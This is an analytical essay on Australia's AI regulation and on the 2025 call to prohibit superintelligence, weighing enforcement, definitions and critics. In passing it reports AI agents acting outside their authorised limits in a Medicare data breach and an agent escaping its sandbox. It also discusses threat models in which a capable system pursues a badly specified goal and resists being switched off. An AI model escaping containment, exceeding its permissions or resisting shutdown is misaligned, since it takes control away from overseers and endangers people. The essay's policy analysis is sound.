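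In October the committee sent Albanese early advice, summarised in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and to let companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Walsh thought the committee's members had been too gentle with Kwon. When Walsh appeared on 21 October, Senator Jonathon Duniam demanded to know why he hadn't sent them the harder questions himself, according to Brookes's *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (2026).

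On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. As Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported, these companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents, or face significant penalties. Later that month, the committee's final report made more than 40 recommendations, including payment for creators whose work trains AI models. Neither the announced measures nor the recommendations are law yet.

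### How much expertise does regulation need?

Williams and Walsh both want Australia to invest more, but they mainly disagree about whether regulation should wait until it has. Within three weeks of Williams's remark, Simon Lucey, director of AIML, said in comments collected by Scimex (2023) that the country needed to both legislate and invest.

The best argument for waiting is that good rules depend on the expertise of the people who write and enforce them. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University told Information Age in 2024 that much of the proposed regulation "requires knowledge and expertise that we just don't have". But she thought Australia should start training the experts, and didn't say it should drop the rules. Carolyn Semmler, a psychologist at the University of Adelaide, welcomed the guardrails but warned that there was little evidence about the risks that emerge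 when people use AI in places like hospitals and law firms. Without that evidence, a regulator could easily spend its time on the wrong risks.

A country doesn't need to build a technology to regulate it. Australia no longer mass-produces cars, but it still sets safety standards for the ones it imports. A country does need people who can test the product, and testing an AI model is harder than testing brakes, because the same model can do thousands of jobs and may behave differently in each.

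Some rules, such as banning deepfake nudes or making developers pay for news articles, need hardly any technical expertise. Australians learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened, and a law requiring companies to report such incidents promptly would have helped even if no one in government could build a language model. Williams's objection is much stronger against the independent evaluations that Albanese has promised, because a regulator that can't judge the results would have to trust the developer's account of them.

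Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, suggested in his comments for Scimex that obligations should fall mainly on frontier developers, because they are usually best placed to manage the risks. This reduces the burden on small Australian firms, but it means regulating foreign companies. Bello y Villarino and Fraser doubt that Australia has much influence over them. Albanese thinks it does, because AI needs land and energy, which Australia has in abundance. That gives Australia some power over companies that want to build data centres there, but less over those that only sell services to Australians from servers overseas.

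Waiting to regulate also carries risks. Bello y Villarino and Fraser quote David Collingridge, an English scholar of technology, who observed almost 50 years ago that when regulation is easy to change, nobody can foresee the need for change, and by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. The difficulty of foreseeing the need supports Williams's view that it was too early to regulate, while the difficulty of making changes later supports Walsh. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, sided with Walsh on this point in a 2026 speech, arguing that by the time the evidence on frontier risks is undeniable, it may be too late to get ahead of them.

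Australia is now trying to build AI expertise and write rules at the same time. Its AI Safety Institute has agreements with frontier developers and is meant to give regulators technical help, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. Australian researchers have also joined other countries in testing whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reported that the institute's initial funding was A$29.9 million. This happens to equal the 2018–19 AI budget that Williams cited in her 2019 paper.

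## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Williams signed it and explained why in The Conversation. In the copy that Stuff published, she writes that the institute released the Statement "today", so her article came out with the launch. She was calling for a worldwide ban when the government of her own country, Australia, was about to drop its mandatory guardrails.

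### What the Statement asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is one sentence long, with a short paragraph of context. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. The institute doesn't specify who would impose the ban, how anyone would measure a consensus, or which countries' publics would have to agree.

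More than 700 people signed the call before its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in modern AI, to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. Williams emphasizes this breadth. It shows that the worry crosses party lines, but only some of the signatories know enough about AI for their signatures to be evidence that the danger is real.

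The institute also commissioned a poll of Americans. The results appear in the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates five months late. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since someone can dislike the status quo without opposing the race, or have no opinion. The relevant figure is 64%, which is still a clear majority.

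The 2023 pause letter, from the same institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The pause was to be "public and verifiable", and governments were to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. The letter applied to work that a few companies could have stopped immediately, whereas the Statement calls for a ban, with no end date, on something that nobody has yet built.

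More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, and no pause followed. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected one, because executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Williams doesn't seem to have commented on the letter in 2023. In 2025 she mentioned it only to say that the new Statement was not "a call for a temporary pause, as we saw in 2023".

Williams called the Statement an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley who signed it, described it more mildly, as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are defensible, because the ban is conditional but no developer can meet the conditions today, so in practice it would begin as an ordinary ban.

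### Williams's argument

Williams's argument, as Asia Times printed it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Leading AI companies openly intend to build superintelligence, and they have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on it.
2. A superintelligent system could pursue a badly specified goal so skilfully that people could not stop it.
3. Governments have concentrated on AI's applications, such as biased algorithms and automated jobs, and have neglected the companies' ultimate goal.
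4. People can have better medicine, science and education without superintelligence.

The claim about the companies' intentions is the easiest to accept. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and discuss superintelligence as something to plan for.

Williams illustrates the danger of badly specified goals with a superintelligent agent given the task of ending climate change. The agent might decide to eliminate humans because they produce the greenhouse gases. She also borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which converts all of Earth's matter, including people, into raw material. In both examples, the harm comes from an incomplete instruction rather than from malice. The instruction leaves out nearly everything people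 care about, because a person giving it to a colleague would never need to add "without killing everybody". Such a goal does little damage until a system is capable enough to carry out the extreme plan. A system that capable also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, since it can't make paperclips while it is off.

These examples are a little dated because they assume a system that takes its instructions too literally. Today's language models usually grasp what a user left unsaid, and one asked how to end climate change will talk about solar panels. But a system can understand what people want without reliably acting on it. Developers train models to behave well by rewarding conduct they can observe, which is an imperfect substitute for the conduct they want. The examples are best read as illustrations of what happens if that training fails in a very capable system, and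 they don't show how likely that failure is.

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside their authorised limits, as in the Medicare breach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that September after an agent escaped its sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain it. None of these agents was superintelligent, and people regained control. The incidents support Williams's claim that developers can't guarantee control, but they provide much less evidence about whether a loss of control would be permanent.

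OpenAI has since added an argument that Williams's examples don't cover. "Even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI", its leaders wrote, something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If so, giving AI the right goals would not be enough, because people could get everything they asked for and still have no real say in what happened next.

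Williams also compares superintelligence with earlier cases in which people lost control of something they had made or introduced. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks created products so intricate that even their designers couldn't foresee how they would interact. Australians brought in cane toads to eat pests, but the toads devastated native species instead. The toads are the better comparison because nobody has managed to get rid of them, whereas governments could intervene during the financial crisis. Neither case involved anything that could outwit the people trying to fix it, so Williams needs the argument about goals to show that superintelligence could end humanity rather than just cause serious harm.

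Her claim about governance was largely fair in 2025 but is less so now. The regulator that Albanese announced in November 2026 would supervise the companies that develop the most capable models, as well as how others use those models. It would make the models safer to build but wouldn't forbid the companies to aim at superintelligence.

Williams also claims that nobody needs superintelligence. OpenAI's leaders write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases, which rather supports her, since today's AI isn't superintelligent. They would reply that smarter systems would find more. Williams doesn't estimate what the world would give up by waiting. If superintelligence could cure a disease ten years sooner, the ban would lead to deaths that could have been prevented, and she would have to argue that the risk outweighs them. I think she could,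 given what she believes about the risk, but she avoids the comparison by saying that the benefits don't require superintelligence.

### Research or development?

Williams told readers of The Conversation that she and the other signatories wanted superintelligence "research to stop". The Statement says "development". This may be loose wording, but the difference matters. The ban is meant to last at least until scientists reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe, which would be almost impossible if nobody could research how to make it safe.

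However, a ban on development alone might be too narrow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty that would also stop research that advances towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. Williams's wording may therefore be closer than the Statement's to what enforcement requires, provided that safety research continues, though she doesn't make that exception herself.

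### The advice to businesses

Williams's BusinessThink article is undated but most likely from late 2025. She describes people signing in the hours after the launch on 22 October 2025, and her byline still gives the UNSW chair she left in 2026. She writes that the number of signatories rose 100-fold within hours, which looks too high. Starting from 700, that would mean 70,000, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at over 50,000 after the launch.

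The argument is much the same as in The Conversation, but Williams gives managers an alternative to aim for. She calls it controllable AI, meaning systems that are powerful, transparent and aligned with human values. She ends with advice for five groups:

| Who | What Williams recommends |
|---|---|
| Boards and chief executives | Define where human judgement keeps authority over AI decisions |
| Technology chiefs | Record each system's objectives, who may decide what, and where people supervise it |
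| Risk and compliance teams | Test whether a system's objectives could lead to outcomes that harm people |
| Investors | Treat concentrated AI capability and gaps in governance as business risks |
| Policymakers and industry bodies | Support scientific consensus, public participation and cross-border guardrails |

Her advice to risk teams is the most useful because it lets companies check their own systems for the problem in the paperclip story. A lender could ask what its system would do if it pursued only repayment rates. The system might refuse everyone with an unusual job. Asking this is good practice with any AI, and it builds on her earlier advice to write ethical guidelines and keep auditing.

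Williams's advice would do almost nothing to prevent superintelligence. A company could follow all her recommendations for boards, technology chiefs and risk teams while buying its AI from the labs racing to build superintelligence. Investors have more influence, since the race depends on their money, but Williams asks them only to assess the risk, not to stop funding the race. This is surprisingly gentle, given that she compares the pursuit of superintelligence to unregulated nuclear proliferation.

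### Could anyone enforce a ban?

The most common objection is practical. AiNews' *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears* asked who would enforce the prohibition and what would happen if some countries ignored it. The senior leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta didn't sign, and AiNews suggested that competition was one reason, because a company that stops expects its rivals to continue. Williams doesn't address this objection in either article.

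Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement with legal prohibitions and several overlapping methods of verification. They believe it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they warn that new methods of building AI could weaken it, and they admit that the political will doesn't exist. In the longer 2025 version, they also accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they think racing would be worse.

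The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rival plan in July 2026. The group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not avoid it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", with AI companies disclosing everything except their model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. In the accompanying scenario, *AI 2040*, governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast.

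Readers soon pointed out weaknesses in the plan. One argued that controls on giant data centres would fail if a researcher published an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict the sharing of such ideas. An author replied that the plan already tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting what researchers can tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader noted that if the American and Chinese governments both had such an algorithm, each could run it secretly.

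I find the hardware point the most serious. A ban is feasible while building the best models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Each improvement in efficiency makes a ban harder to enforce. This gives supporters a reason to hurry, but a prohibition with no end date, like the one Williams signed, would need increasingly strong enforcement to last.

An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile. If it delayed superintelligence by ten years and then collapsed, that might be enough time to make the technology much safer. The delay would be less valuable if the work moved to secret projects run by whoever was least willing to follow the rules.

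Politics may be less of an obstacle than it was when the Statement came out. At that time, Axios judged in *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) that people who feared catastrophe from AI had lost their influence with US policymakers. By July 2026, Axios was reporting that the Trump administration had "just" come around to the idea of AI safety, though that is still far from a treaty with China.

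### What exactly would be illegal?

Critics also say that superintelligence is too vague to prohibit. The Statement defines it by performance on "essentially all cognitive tasks", the launch release uses "most cognitive tasks", and Williams's definition is stricter than either. An AI could easily meet one of these definitions and not the others. Timing is also a problem because a regulator who waits for a system to pass the test can't act until someone has built it.

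The Future of Life Institute faced a similar complaint in 2023, when people asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation used to train a model. A law could apply the same measure to superintelligence by prohibiting training runs above some computation limit.

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders also proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better prediction, and usually a more capable model.

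Labs train a model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text, then learns skills such as coding and problem solving through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Perplexity covers only the first stage. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, warns in the response *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would miss. Models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

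The objection can therefore be answered, but an enforceable ban would have to prohibit something that inspectors can measure, and would have to apply well before superintelligence. It would then also prohibit some systems that are very useful but not superintelligent. Williams tells businesses that the Statement is "not a call to halt innovation", but it is hard to see how a workable version could avoid halting some innovation.

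OpenAI's proposal is also much weaker than the Statement, even though its leaders write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That's a bit harsh, since having to demonstrate safeguards could slow labs considerably. But OpenAI would let development continue unless it reaches a limit, while the Statement would prohibit it until the conditions are met.

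### Does the warning distract from present harms?

Critics called the 2023 letter a "hot mess" of "AI hype", according to The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics*. They worry that talk of extinction makes AI companies' products sound more impressive and draws attention away from people AI is already harming. This criticism partly applies to Williams, who calls bias, privacy and jobs "important issues" but complains that governments have concentrated on them.

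In 2023 the institute replied that it was concerned about both kinds of risk and had supported the EU's AI Act and action against misleading claims about AI. Williams could make the same reply, since she worked on privacy and trust for years before she wrote about superintelligence. Politicians have limited time, but Australia's parliamentary committee examined deepfakes, copyright and the most capable models in the same inquiry. The two kinds of risk also overlap. Inspectors who can tell whether an agent stays within its authorised limits would be useful to a hospital today, whatever happens with superintelligence.

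### Did Williams change her mind?

Williams called for regulation in 2019 and again in her 2023 essay, but she also told the panel in 2023 that Australia should "stop all efforts", which could be read as opposing regulation. She had grounds to reconsider by 2025, since AI had improved enormously in those two years and she writes about the breakthroughs of "the past few years". But a simple conversion doesn't fit her history, because she would have had to abandon her earlier support for regulation and then recover it.

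Another possibility is that on the panel she was discussing what Australia should do about AI in general, while in 2025 she was discussing what the whole world should do about one goal. Her 2025 articles separate rules for applications from a decision about superintelligence. This distinction would also help explain her view in 2023 that it was too early to understand AI's effects. If a chatbot causes unexpected trouble, the government can pass a law afterwards. But Williams writes that superintelligence could be "a point of no return", and if the first evidence of harm is a catastrophe, it would come too late to act on. A person could consistently want to go slowly on ordinary rules and act early on superintelligence.

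This is the best defence of her position, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A worldwide ban would need national laws, and Australia would have to inspect its own data centres. If the country was unable to regulate chatbots, it would hardly be ready to police superintelligence. She also told policymakers in 2025 to support cross-border guardrails, and complained that no government had a coherent framework for restricting such systems. A government that had stopped "all efforts" would have no such framework either.

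There is also no sign that she had the distinction in mind in 2023. InnovationAus didn't report her mentioning superintelligence on the panel, and a comment from her on the pause letter that year would have helped to settle the matter. Neither of her 2025 articles mentions the panel remark, and she doesn't appear to have explained it anywhere else. The distinction probably reflects what she believed by 2025, but the remark is harder to reconcile with anything she wrote before or after it, and I suspect she overstated her view.
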